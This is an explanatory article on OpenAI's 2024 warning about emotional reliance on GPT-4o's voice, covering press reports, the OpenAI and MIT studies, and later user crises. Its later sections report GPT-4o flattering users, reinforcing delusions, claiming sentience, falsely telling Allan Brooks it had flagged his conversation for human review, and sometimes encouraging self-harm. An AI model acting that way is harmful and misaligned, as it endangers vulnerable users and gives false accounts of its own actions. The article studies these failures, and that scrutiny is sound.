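# OpenAI's 2024 warning about emotional reliance on GPT-4o's voice

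## What the system card said and how the press reported it

GPT-4o is an AI model that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in May 2024. The "o" stands for "omni" because a single neural network takes in text, sound, images and video, and can answer in speech. On 8 August 2024 OpenAI published the model's system card, a document in which a developer reports a model's tests, known risks and safeguards. Most of OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) deals with dangers such as voice cloning, hacking and biological weapons. But a short section, 5.1, warns that people might bond with a model that talks like a person, come to rely on it, and feel less need of one another.

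OpenAI headed the section "Anthropomorphization and Emotional Reliance". Anthropomorphization means attributing human traits or behaviour to nonhuman things. Emotional reliance is the company's term for attachment to or dependence on a model, though the section does not define it. OpenAI's later policies target reliance that displaces relationships, well-being or obligations. Most of the public interest went to the voice. Section 5.1 leaves open whether people rely on ChatGPT because of the voice or because of other features and hours of use.

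### The launch

Before GPT-4o, ChatGPT spoke through Standard Voice Mode, which OpenAI released in September 2023. It chained three models: one transcribed the user's speech, another wrote an answer, and a third read the answer aloud. OpenAI put the average delay at 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode instead uses one model, GPT-4o, which takes in speech and answers in speech. GPT-4o replies in 320 milliseconds on average, about as long as people pause between turns in conversation.

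The demonstration on 13 May 2024 made the new voice famous. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation of November 2025, describe a voice that sighed, paused for breath and grew so flirtatious on the live stream that OpenAI cut the sound. Viewers compared it with *Her*, Spike Jonze's 2013 film about a man who falls in love with a voice assistant and ends up heartbroken. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had invited the comparison. 404 Media reported that he posted the word "her" that day and likened the new ChatGPT to "AI from the movies". Scarlett Johansson, who voiced the assistant in the film, then complained that one of ChatGPT's voices sounded "eerily similar" to her own, although she had refused to license it. OpenAI suspended that voice and denied having imitated her. Gizmodo published *People Are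 Going to Fall in Love With the Flirty GPT-4 Omni* in the week of the demonstration. The idea that people might get attached to the voice was already fairly common when OpenAI included it in a safety document about three months later.

OpenAI had meant to start releasing the voice in late June but put it off, saying that it needed time to reach its launch standard, according to Reuters' *OpenAI starts roll-out of advanced voice mode to some ChatGPT Plus users* (2024). A small group of paying subscribers got Advanced Voice Mode on 30 July, and Axios (2024) reported the company's hope that all subscribers would have it by the fall. The system card came out nine days after that first release. The earliest customers were already talking to the model when OpenAI told the public what its testers had been saying to it. (The company has since changed the voice again: OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card*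 (2026) introduced the models that became ChatGPT's default voice in July 2026.)

### The claims in section 5.1

The section has six paragraphs and makes more separate claims than most summaries suggest. OpenAI first wrote that the risk of anthropomorphization "may be heightened" by GPT-4o's audio capabilities because they make interaction more humanlike. It cited no study and reported no test to support this claim.

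OpenAI also raised the issue of trust. Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently (known as hallucination), and people sometimes believe them. OpenAI suggested that a "human-like, high-fidelity voice" may worsen this problem and lead to "increasingly miscalibrated trust", meaning trust out of line with how often the model is right. For this claim it did cite research: a 2024 paper by Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva on how the fidelity of a voice affects decisions, and a 2011 handbook chapter by Waber and colleagues on social signals in speech. The claim concerns whether users believe the model, which is separate from whether they become emotionally attached to it.

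The section's only observation comes from early testing, which included outside testers and OpenAI's internal user testing. The company noticed people using language that "might indicate forming connections with the model", such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI said these instances appeared benign but showed a need to study what happens over longer periods. It also said that more diverse users, along with academic and internal studies, would help it define the risk more concretely.

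OpenAI also wrote that users might form social relationships with the model and so need less human contact, "potentially benefiting lonely individuals but possibly affecting healthy relationships". A footnote adds that users might do so "Out of preference, or lack of optionality." The reason matters because someone who prefers the chatbot to available friends is giving up human contact for it, while someone who has nobody to talk to was already isolated and may be better off with it. Both would show up in a survey as lonely people who use ChatGPT a lot.

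The claim about social norms is the one most closely tied to speech. OpenAI described its models as "deferential" because users can interrupt and "take the mic" at any moment. Interrupting is rude between people, and the company thought that long practice with a model that always allows it might change what people expect of each other. It offered no evidence for this either, and it is hard to see how a few months of testing could have produced any.

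OpenAI discussed dependence last, attributing the "potential for over-reliance and dependence" to the model's ability to complete tasks while storing details about the user and bringing them up in conversation. It cited a 2023 paper by Pentina, Guo and Fan on whether engagement with chatbots leads to psychological dependence. The mechanism OpenAI described doesn't require audio, since a text-only chatbot could also remember the name of the user's sister and book train tickets. OpenAI closed by promising to study emotional reliance and the ways in which its systems' many features, combined with audio, "may drive behavior". The company was therefore considering at least two possible causes, and it did not rank them.

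### Why researchers expected a voice to matter

OpenAI gave no support for its opening claim, though earlier research did support it. Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2023), in *Mirages. On Anthropomorphism in Dialogue Systems*, gathered findings from psychology, linguistics and computer science on what leads people to treat a conversational program as a person. They cite one view that merely having a voice can be taken as a sign of personhood. Listeners infer a speaker's height, age, dominance, extroversion and emotion from voice alone, and they imagine a body when they cannot see one.

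Hesitations add to the effect. People say "um" and "uh" when they talk, and engineers have built these sounds into synthetic speech, partly to give the system more time. Abercrombie and colleagues point to Duplex, a Google system for making phone calls, whose hesitations helped convince people that they were speaking to a human. In *OpenAI worries people may become emotionally reliant on its new ChatGPT voice*, Duffy noted for CNN that the ChatGPT voice had similar features, including laughter and an occasional "hmm".

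Some users could also be expected to respond more strongly than others. According to the psychological theory that Abercrombie and colleagues rely on, people anthropomorphize largely automatically, then correct themselves as they learn more about the object. Under the same theory, a need for company makes people more likely to anthropomorphize, so chronically lonely people may be more prone to it. If so, the people who bond with a talking model will tend to be those who were already lonely, which is the same difficulty described in OpenAI's footnote.

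This evidence makes it reasonable to expect a voice to increase anthropomorphization, but it is weaker support for the claim that a voice makes people emotionally reliant. *Mirages* is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and voice is only one of the features it lists. The others include first-person pronouns, expressions of sympathy, opinions and claims to have done human things, all of which work in text. One of the findings about speech even suggests that it can reduce trust, because hesitations can lower a listener's confidence in an answer.

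People also respond this way to programs without a voice. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, distinguish anthropomorphizing by users from anthropomorphic design, the humanlike cues a developer builds in. They describe the "ELIZA effect", in which users read more understanding or empathy into a program than its workings justify. The name comes from Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot ELIZA, which people used by typing.

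RealClearBooks' *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us* (2024) recounts that a few days after Standard Voice Mode came out in September 2023, OpenAI's head of safety posted about an emotional conversation with it on stress and work-life balance. "I felt heard & warm," she wrote, and wondered whether therapy was like this. That voice mode took several seconds to respond and could not pick up her tone. One post proves little, but it suggests that a voice did not need GPT-4o's realism to move someone, and perhaps that much of the effect came from the words.

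### How much the testers' remarks can bear

OpenAI engaged more than 100 outside red teamers, people who look for a model's failures and risks before or during its release. They spoke 45 languages between them, came from 29 countries, and worked from early March to late June 2024. In the first of four phases, 10 people tested early versions of the model with single prompts and replies. The second phase had 30 people and included some longer conversations, and the third had 65 people. The final phase, also with 65 people, was the only one in which testers held real-time conversations in Advanced Voice Mode on the iPhone app, roughly as customers later would.

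That is a respectable effort for finding failures, but it is weak evidence for a claim about attachment. OpenAI did not report how many testers used the language of "shared bonds", in how many conversations, in which phase, or whether they were outsiders or its own staff. It also did not report whether people who typed to the model said similar things, and without that comparison the remarks cannot show that the voice played any part.

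The quoted sentence is ambiguous. A tester on their last day of access could have said "This is our last day together" as a statement of fact. OpenAI had also asked its red teamers to cover "emotional perception and anthropomorphism risks", so some may have said affectionate things to see how the model would respond.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries later reported that red teamers with early access to Advanced Voice Mode said "thank you" to the chatbot more often and told it "I'll miss you" when testing ended. "I'll miss you" is harder to read as a bare statement of fact than the line in the system card, and it suggests that line was not an isolated case. Like the system card, their account gives no numbers, and it does not explain what "more often" is compared with.

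OpenAI's other tests were badly suited to filling these gaps. For most of its safety evaluations, the company converted existing written prompts into synthetic speech, played them to GPT-4o and scored only the text of the replies. No human users took part, so these evaluations could not measure whether people became attached to the model.

OpenAI was able to run large studies with people, as it did for persuasion, one of four categories in the Preparedness Framework it uses to track catastrophic risks. It surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states without competitive Senate races. Participants either listened to an audio clip or held a conversation, with GPT-4o or a human as the speaker, and OpenAI measured how far their preferences between hypothetical parties moved. Conversations with the model had 65% of the effect of conversations with a human, and the model's audio clips had 78% of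 the effect of human ones. The web version of the card also gives the underlying figures, which were 5.74% against 8.85% for conversations and 6.08% against 7.82% for clips. After a week, the effect of the model's conversations had shrunk to 0.82%, and that of its clips was slightly below zero.

For persuasion, OpenAI had a human baseline, a sample size, a follow-up and thresholds registered in advance. (On those thresholds, voice rated as low risk and text crossed marginally into medium, though the two studies used different methods, so their results are not directly comparable.) It had none of these for attachment. Part of the reason must be that attachment grows over weeks, which makes it slower and more expensive to study than a change of opinion after one conversation. It is also likely that OpenAI didn't measure emotional reliance because it was not among the framework's four categories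 and so had no threshold that required measurement.

The same contrast appears in the safeguards. OpenAI had done something specific about the other risks that it associated with the voice:

| Risk | OpenAI's response | Result it reported |
|---|---|---|
| The model speaks in an unapproved voice, such as the user's own | Preset voices only, plus a classifier that blocks any other | Caught 100% of meaningful deviations in internal tests |
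| The model identifies a speaker by voice | Training to refuse | Correct refusals rose from 83% to 98% |
| The model guesses at traits such as intelligence, or states an accent as fact | Training to refuse or to hedge | Correct responses rose from 60% to 84% |
| Erotic or violent speech | A filter on the transcript of the user's request | None |
| Emotional reliance | Further study | None |

Emotional reliance is the only row without a safeguard, and it is one of the rows without a result. OpenAI put it under "Societal Impacts", next to medicine and scientific research, rather than among the "known risks and limitations" for which safeguards were still in development.

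### The press coverage

Reporters had a short, heavily hedged text and one very quotable sentence. Of the reports considered here, Quartz's stayed closest to the original. Quartz kept the phrase "might indicate forming connections" and wrote that the voice feature "could" raise the risk of people seeing the model as humanlike. Its one embellishment was attributing the farewell to "one user", which OpenAI had not done.

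The Hill's *OpenAI warns people might become emotionally reliant on its ChatGPT voice mode* kept the "might" in its headline and most of the hedges below it, but it reported that audio means the risk of anthropomorphization "is heightened", where OpenAI had written "may be". The New York Times made the same slip in a report that also ran as The Star's *Can you be emotionally reliant on an AI voice?* (2024). Both reports also made OpenAI's sentence on relationships firmer, changing "possibly affecting" to "negatively impact" in one and "adversely affect" in the other. OpenAI surely meant a negative effect, since it contrasted "affecting" with "benefiting", but its wording was more tentative.

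Duffy's CNN story quoted OpenAI accurately on human contact, including the word "might". But her opening sentence said that reliance on ChatGPT for companionship could lead to "dependence" because of the human-sounding voice, which would have led readers to think OpenAI had named the voice as the cause. In section 5.1, that word belongs to the sentence about memory and completing tasks, and The Hill reported it that way. Tom's Guide's *GPT-4o voice is so good it could make users 'emotionally attached'* (2024) attributed the risk even more bluntly to how natural the voice sounds.

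Two outlets turned the remarks into a finding. TechRadar's *OpenAI is worried that ChatGPT-4o users are developing feelings for the chatbot* said the model's capabilities "seem to be causing some users to become increasingly attached", though OpenAI had reported neither a cause nor an increase. Vox went further in *People are falling in love with — and getting addicted to — AI voices*, which Samuel (2024) opened by presenting the farewell as something one might say to a lover. In the next lines, which AllSides (2024) reproduced, Samuel wrote that OpenAI had observed "users forming an emotional relationship with the AI", one they seemed sad to give up. Other evidence may have supported the headline, but section 5.1 mentions neither love nor addiction, and OpenAI reported only "language that might indicate" a connection, not a relationship. Samuel did quote the sentence on memory and dependence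 in full.

TechRadar also noted that OpenAI appeared to have no specific measures against attachment, although it had them for other risks.

Outside experts said little about section 5.1 itself. The fullest comment came from Blase Ur, a University of Chicago computer scientist who studies how people interact with computers, in a New York Times report carried by The Star. Ur thought OpenAI had found reasons for both comfort and concern about its product, and he was not sure the testing was "enough". He said that cars and aircraft go through vast amounts of testing against external standards, whereas OpenAI was "kind of rushing forward" in an arms race. He objected that developers seemed to release a model and then watch for trouble, when they could have designed for safety from the start. He also thought that a voice able to "toy with our emotions" would reach many people who were emotionally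 fragile after the pandemic.

Duffy quoted Liesel Sharabi of Arizona State University, who studies technology and human communication. The quote came from an interview in June, two months before the card appeared. Sharabi worried about people forming deep connections with a technology that keeps changing and might not last, a concern that applies to any chatbot, with or without a voice.

OpenAI carried out the further study it had promised. That autumn, its safety researchers began working with a team at the MIT Media Lab on two studies of emotional engagement with ChatGPT. One of them assigned people to use voice or text, which provided the comparison that the system card lacked.

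## What a controlled trial and usage data found about voice

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published the two studies together in March 2025, and both papers had authors from both organizations. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) examined how customers were already using the product. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reported a four-week trial that randomly assigned participants to talk to ChatGPT or type. Phang and colleagues expected real-time speech to draw out more emotional use than text. The usage data appeared to support this, but the trial mostly did not.

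### Emotional language in everyday use

To protect customers' privacy, the researchers used a language model to search the conversations instead of reading them. It looked for affective cues, which are signs of emotion or closeness such as a pet name or a request for comfort. The researchers wrote 25 automatic classifiers for this, drawing partly on data from the GPT-4o red teaming. Five check a whole conversation for the broad themes of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence. The other 20 detect specific behaviour, such as a user expressing affection or the model calling someone "honey", and run only when a related broad theme is found.

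Phang and colleagues ran the classifiers on 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024. Most cues appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. But the cues were also slightly more common, on average, in the older, slower Standard Voice Mode than in Advanced Voice Mode. This weakens the gap between voice and text as evidence for OpenAI's warning, because if lifelike sound were the main reason for the gap, the cues should have been much more common in Advanced Voice Mode.

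The small difference between the two voice modes might come from novelty. Phang and colleagues point out that Advanced Voice Mode was new and that people may not have got used to it yet. Someone trying out a new feature might ask for accents and jokes before discussing personal problems, whereas Standard Voice Mode had been around for a year and had regular users. The comparison does not rule out some effect of realism, but it makes realism an unlikely explanation for most of a gap of 3 to 10 times.

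A simpler explanation is that people choose how to talk to ChatGPT according to what they want from it. Someone who needs a spreadsheet formula will usually type, and someone who wants company may well prefer to talk. The way the researchers counted could also have widened the gap. In the basic version of the method, one message with a cue is enough to mark the whole conversation, so conversations with more messages have more chances to qualify. Phang and colleagues note that voice users may ask their questions one at a time where text users would put them all in one message. (They ran a separate analysis to adjust for the length of conversations.)

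The researchers also compared heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode with a random sample of its users. Heavy users were those who ranked among the top 1,000 by number of Advanced Voice Mode messages on at least one day. In mid-November 2024, 1,743 heavy users and 2,333 people from the random sample answered a survey. Heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to feel distress when its voice or personality changed. In both groups, only a minority considered it a friend or preferred it to talking face to face. The respondents may not have been typical, because the survey was voluntary and appeared only on the website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

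In the conversation data, which covered about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mainly English, a small group accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional language. Most users almost never triggered most of the classifiers for emotional cues. In the top tenth the cues appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. Over periods of up to three months, rates stayed level or fell for most heavy users but rose for a small group. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the model or something in the users' lives had caused those increases.

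The comparison of heavy and ordinary users shows that emotional use and heavy use go together. It can't support The Decoder's headline about the studies, which said that the advanced voice feature draws heavy users into emotional bonds, because everyone in the comparison used that feature. To find out whether the voice is responsible, researchers had to assign users to voice or text instead of letting them choose.

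### How the trial worked

OpenAI described the trial as a way to learn how features such as the model's personality and "modality" (voice or text) affect people. The researchers recruited 2,539 participants, and the 981 who completed the study received $100 each. Each participant had a ChatGPT account set up for the trial and had to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

Participants were randomly assigned to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. Both voices used Advanced Voice Mode, with hidden instructions that made the neutral one professional and emotionally distant and the engaging one livelier than ChatGPT's default. Participants were also randomly assigned to one of three kinds of conversation. Some got a personal topic each day, such as their most treasured memory, some got a practical one, such as budgeting, and the rest could talk about whatever they liked.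 This made nine groups of about 109 people each. Nearly 70% of the participants had never used ChatGPT's voice before.

The researchers used questionnaires to measure four outcomes: loneliness, socialization (contact with real people), emotional dependence (distress at separation from the chatbot and a felt need for it), and problematic use (compulsive or unhealthy use of the chatbot). The table gives the results as the two papers first reported them in March 2025.

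| Outcome | Scale | First score taken | Voice compared with text, at equal usage time | People who used ChatGPT more | Additional effect of long use with the neutral voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | Start of trial | Lower | Higher | None reported |
| Socialization | 0 to 5 | Start of trial | No advantage reported | Lower | Lower |
| Emotional dependence | 1 to 5 | End of week one | Lower | Higher | None reported |
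| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | End of week one | Lower | Higher | Higher |

At equal usage time, people who talked to ChatGPT did better on three of the four measures than people who typed. The system card would lead readers to expect nearly the opposite. The neutral voice lost some of its advantage among heavy users, which is odd if emotional warmth is what makes a voice risky.

The classifier results gave little support to the warning either. The engaging voice produced more affective cues than the neutral voice, but its users did not clearly respond with more of their own. The text version of ChatGPT produced more than either voice. Because the gap of 3 to 10 times did not reappear when people could not choose between talking and typing, Phang and colleagues concluded that people who want emotional engagement tend to choose voice. This is probably the most useful result in the two papers,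 because it explains how ordinary usage data could make voice seem to cause emotional engagement when it didn't.

### The problem with comparing people at equal usage time

The favourable result for voice depends on holding usage time constant, but voice seems to have increased usage time. Fang and colleagues reported that participants averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice (28% more than text) and 6.16 with the engaging voice (42% more than text).

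Suppose talking is slightly better for people than typing, minute for minute, but also keeps them on ChatGPT longer, and the extra time makes them more dependent. An analysis that compares five minutes of talking with five minutes of typing would measure the benefit per minute but miss any harm from the extra time, even though a customer who switches from typing to talking would experience both.

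Whether the engaging voice is worse than text overall depends on how its benefit at equal time compares with any harm from longer use. Fang and colleagues report the effect of daily time per standard deviation, a measure of how widely usage varied, rather than per minute. Judging from their other figures, one standard deviation was roughly 2.7 minutes a day. Average daily use was 1.21 minutes higher with the neutral voice than with text, or about 0.45 standard deviations, and 1.81 minutes higher with the engaging voice, or about 0.67. So if longer use does cause harm, the engaging voice would be worse overall if its benefit at equal time were less than about two-thirds of the harm from one standard deviation of additional use.

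An illustration with invented numbers may help. Say that either voice lowers the dependence score by 0.05 points at equal time, and that each standard deviation of additional use raises it by 0.10. The neutral voice's additional time then adds 0.045 points, which almost cancels the benefit. The engaging voice's additional time adds 0.067, so its users end up 0.017 points more dependent than people who typed. An analysis at equal time would still report that both voices reduced dependence. (This leaves out the additional effects of long use with the neutral voice, which would make voice look worse on socialization and problematic use.)

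Another problem, which also makes the voice look better, is that matching people on time tends to compare ordinary voice users with unusually enthusiastic text users. Someone who spent six minutes a day with the engaging voice was a typical user of it, while someone who spent six minutes a day typing was well above the average for text and was probably keener on the chatbot to begin with. Random assignment made the two groups alike, but they stop being alike once the analysis adjusts for time spent, which was determined after assignment.

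Some of the additional minutes may come from the pace of speech and not from any greater attraction, since listening to an answer usually takes longer than reading it. The text average was also below the five minutes that participants had agreed to, which suggests either that many of them did less than the minimum or that the researchers' estimate of usage time missed some of their reading and typing. However, the group with the engaging voice and no assigned topic was the most common among the top tenth of users by time. People in that group were also more likely than those in the other open-ended groups to use ChatGPT for small talk. This fits the idea that an appealing voice can draw some people into longer use, though Phang and colleagues describe it as a pattern and did not test it.

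The researchers also did not assign anyone to use ChatGPT for longer. Phang and colleagues found that people with less social contact at the start tended to use it slightly more (a correlation of −0.09, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). People who used it more also tended to lose more social contact during the trial (−0.217), with usage time accounting for about 5% of the differences in how people's social contact changed. Heavy use might have caused some of that loss, or people whose social lives were getting worse might have turned to the chatbot. The illustration above assumes that the time itself causes the harm, which this trial cannot establish.

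### Whether voice made no difference

Comparing the groups as randomly assigned, without adjusting for time, avoids most of these problems. The comparison includes both the effect of voice per minute and any effect it has by lengthening use. The revised version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported "no significant effects" from the experimental conditions. Its abstract no longer mentioned benefits of voice. It still reported that people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse in every condition, and that those who trusted it more or felt more drawn to it were more dependent.

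The benefits reported in the first version were already open to doubt. The analysis behind them has 4,896 degrees of freedom, a number that roughly reflects how many separate observations went into it. That is almost exactly five for each of the 981 participants, which suggests that the researchers treated each person's weekly answers as if they came from different people. This makes chance differences look more reliable than they are. Another analysis in the same version accounted for repeated answers from the same person and showed no significant effect of voice.

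Saying that voice made no difference is closer to the evidence than either the early reports of a benefit or The Decoder's headline about emotional bonds, but it is still too strong. With about 327 people in each mode, a simple comparison of two modes would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of around 0.22 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small. A large average effect over four weeks is therefore unlikely. The trial could easily have missed a smaller one, though, and even a small average effect could matter across hundreds of millions of users.

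The trial also didn't isolate the sound of the voice. The hidden instructions gave both voices new personalities, while people in the text group apparently got ChatGPT's usual one. The text version was the most emotionally expressive of the three, so if a warm manner and a voice both increase attachment, the two effects could have offset each other. People in the voice groups could also type to ChatGPT, which would have reduced any difference further. A cleaner test would have some people read and others hear the same words.

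Another weakness is that about 61% of the people recruited did not complete the study. If people left for different reasons in different groups, the remaining groups could no longer be compared fairly. The researchers also took the first emotional dependence score only after a week of use, so it included any attachment that formed in the first few days, when a humanlike voice is most surprising. They published before OpenAI's spring 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model more inclined to agree with and flatter its users.

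The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it cannot show what four weeks of ChatGPT did to people overall. Participants ended it slightly less lonely but also socializing less, and either change might have happened anyway. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with a companion chatbot by text or to go without one, and found no significant overall effect on social health after 21 days. That study had no voice condition, so it can't settle whether voice matters, but its result makes it less likely that a few weeks of ordinary chatbot use harms the average person's social life.

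Both trials were much better suited to studying average users than the few who become deeply attached. Phang and colleagues found the clearest increases in dependence and problematic use among the people who used ChatGPT most. But the top tenth of participants by usage time was only about 98 people, or around 11 in each of the nine groups if spread evenly, which is far too few to show whether voice affects heavy users differently. Participants were also paid to use a chatbot for four weeks, with a voice they had not chosen. Their situation was very different from that of someone who chooses to talk to ChatGPT for hours every night, and Phang and colleagues urged future researchers to concentrate on such users.

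## What users' accounts, case reports and lawsuits show

Most of what the public knows about people who talk to ChatGPT for hours a day comes from journalists, lawsuits and chat logs that users handed over. These accounts began to accumulate in 2025, and they mix three problems: a user may become attached to the model, the model may flatter a user into false beliefs (which researchers call sycophancy), or it may respond badly to someone in crisis. OpenAI's 2024 warning was mainly about attachment, so a death that followed a badly handled conversation about suicide supports the warning only if attachment also played a part. Few accounts mention whether the person spoke or typed.

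### The flattering updates of spring 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o in late March 2025 and again in late April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, in a trial that gave different users different versions, people preferred the answers of the April version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH "felt off" because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to praise the user. OpenAI released it anyway and finished the rollout on 25 April. Users mocked it almost at once. It told one of them that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. The company began to withdraw it on 28 April.

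OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. During training, a model learns to produce answers that score well, and for this update OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. It had also seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that this was common. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI named emotional over-reliance as one of the dangers. These problems all lay in what the model said, so they would have affected people who only typed just as much.

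HH lasted about four days, which is too short to account for most of the harm that people later reported. OpenAI then went back to the March version, which hundreds of millions of people continued to use. OpenAI called this version "more balanced", but Altman had just complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic.

The timing is a weak reason to doubt that the voice was the main cause. Advanced Voice Mode reached its first customers in July 2024, but the strange emails that first alarmed OpenAI's leaders arrived in March 2025, when updates were making the chatbot friendlier. The evidence is weak because ChatGPT was also gaining users, and news stories about the first cases encouraged other people to come forward.

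### Nearly 50 crises

In their November 2025 investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries counted nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT had told a young mother in Maine that she could talk to spirits, and had told a New York accountant that he was living in a computer simulation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not say how many of these people used GPT-4o's voice.

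The count is a minimum and can't be used to calculate a rate. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users that spring at 500 million. In a group that size, many people would have had a breakdown without ChatGPT, and many whose breakdowns it contributed to would never have spoken to a reporter.

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old father in Toronto with no psychiatric history, developed a delusion while using ChatGPT. According to a case summary by Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, he began by discussing thought experiments and came to believe that he had found a world-changing mathematical formula. He kept asking whether it was real, and ChatGPT reassured him more than fifty times. It also persuaded him that the technology underpinning the world was in imminent danger and advised him to contact national security agencies.

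*An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) puts Brooks's exchange with ChatGPT at 300 hours. If all of it fell within the roughly three weeks of his delusion, he averaged about 14 hours a day. He escaped the delusion with help from Google's chatbot Gemini. When he confronted ChatGPT, it told him that it had flagged the conversation to OpenAI for human review as a "high-severity incident", which it had no means of doing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who read the whole log, found the claim so convincing that he asked the company whether ChatGPT had gained the ability. Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff, who sent largely generic replies, including advice on personalization settings.

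Sycophancy is the clearest problem in Brooks's case, followed by the failure to respond once he asked for help. Attachment is harder to see, because he seems to have wanted confirmation of an idea more than company. Nolan does not mention whether Brooks spoke or typed. A million words in 300 hours is about 55 words a minute for both sides combined, roughly a third of the speed of ordinary speech. This is weak evidence that he typed, since a spoken conversation with long pauses could be just as slow.

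Attachment is more prominent in the story of Micky Small, a California screenwriter interviewed for NPR in *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (Bond, 2026). Small was using ChatGPT to work on screenplays when it told her it had been with her "through lifetimes". It named itself Solara, and she was soon spending more than 10 hours a day with it. It told her when and where to meet her soulmate, first at a beach on 27 April and then at a bookstore on 24 May. She went both times and nobody came. She later said she had felt a sense of purpose and "this companionship". Bond uses "voice" to mean Solara's style, and the transcripts suggest Small typed at least some of her messages. Her involvement also began before HH and outlasted it by almost four weeks.

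In a third case, Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with bipolar and schizoaffective disorders, came to believe that he had met a conscious being inside ChatGPT and that OpenAI had killed it. Nolan recounts that ChatGPT at first seemed to encourage his anger, then urged him to seek help. Police shot and killed him the same day, after he reportedly charged at them with a knife.

### What the chat logs add

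In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them from a support group. The logs held 391,562 messages, too many to read closely, so the researchers had a language model label each message using a set of 28 codes, such as "the chatbot claims to be sentient". In a sample they checked by hand, the model's labels were right about 78% of the time. At least 81% of the conversations were with GPT-4o.

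The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages. All 19 users expressed affection for the chatbot and treated it as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it in the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to turn romantic.

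Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages, and the chatbots responded inconsistently. They discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of those cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

Because the researchers excluded logs with no sign of delusion, the study cannot show how common any of this is. The study found that attachment, sycophancy and bad crisis responses tend to occur in the same conversations, which makes it difficult to blame any one of them for the outcome. None of the 28 codes records whether a user was speaking or typing.

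| Case | Spoke or typed | Attachment | Sycophancy | Poor response to crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allan Brooks | Not stated | Unclear | In the chat log | Yes |
| Micky Small | Apparently typed, at least in part | By her own account | In the transcripts | Not the main issue |
| Alex Taylor | Not stated | Reported | Reported | Mixed |
| Adam Raine (see below) | Not stated | Alleged in court | Alleged in court | Reported |
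| 19 users in Moore and colleagues | Not separated | All 19 | Over 70% of chatbot messages | Often |

A full transcript can show what the model said, how often, and what it failed to do. It can prove that a kind of harm is possible, but not what would have happened to the same person without ChatGPT. Researchers quoted by Columbia Magazine see no reason to think that chatbots alone cause psychosis, and suspect that the people in these reports were already close to serious mental illness. Brooks fits that explanation less well, though a person can be vulnerable without ever having had a diagnosis. The number of vulnerable people could still be large. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that between 5% and 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking, and 5% of 500 million weekly users is 25 million people.

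### Grief for GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made its new GPT-5 model the default in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. GPT-5 flattered people less, and many found it cold. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in the second week of February 2026.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag, written by 381 accounts on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and labelled it with up to ten codes. About 27% of the posts expressed an emotional bond with the model, and about 13% described dependence on it for work. One person wrote of being "in full grief mode" and regretted not getting to say goodbye to "Hugh", their name for the chatbot. Another wrote of their chatbot, "Without the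 4o, he's not Rui."

These percentages count posts rather than people, and the ten busiest accounts wrote 28% of them. People also exaggerate in public, especially when they want a company to reverse a decision. Some of the anger was about control of a product that users paid for. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were almost twice as likely as other posts to mention users' rights (27.7% versus 14.9%), but were not clearly more likely to mention grief or friendship.

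The study is a small test of OpenAI's prediction that users might need other people less. In only 27 posts, or 1.8%, did users describe the chatbot as replacing human contact, and the two researchers often disagreed about which posts those were. In 110 posts, users said it relieved loneliness. None of the ten codes concerns the sound of the model. The researchers developed the codes from the posts, so they would probably have created one for voice if many users had been mourning it.

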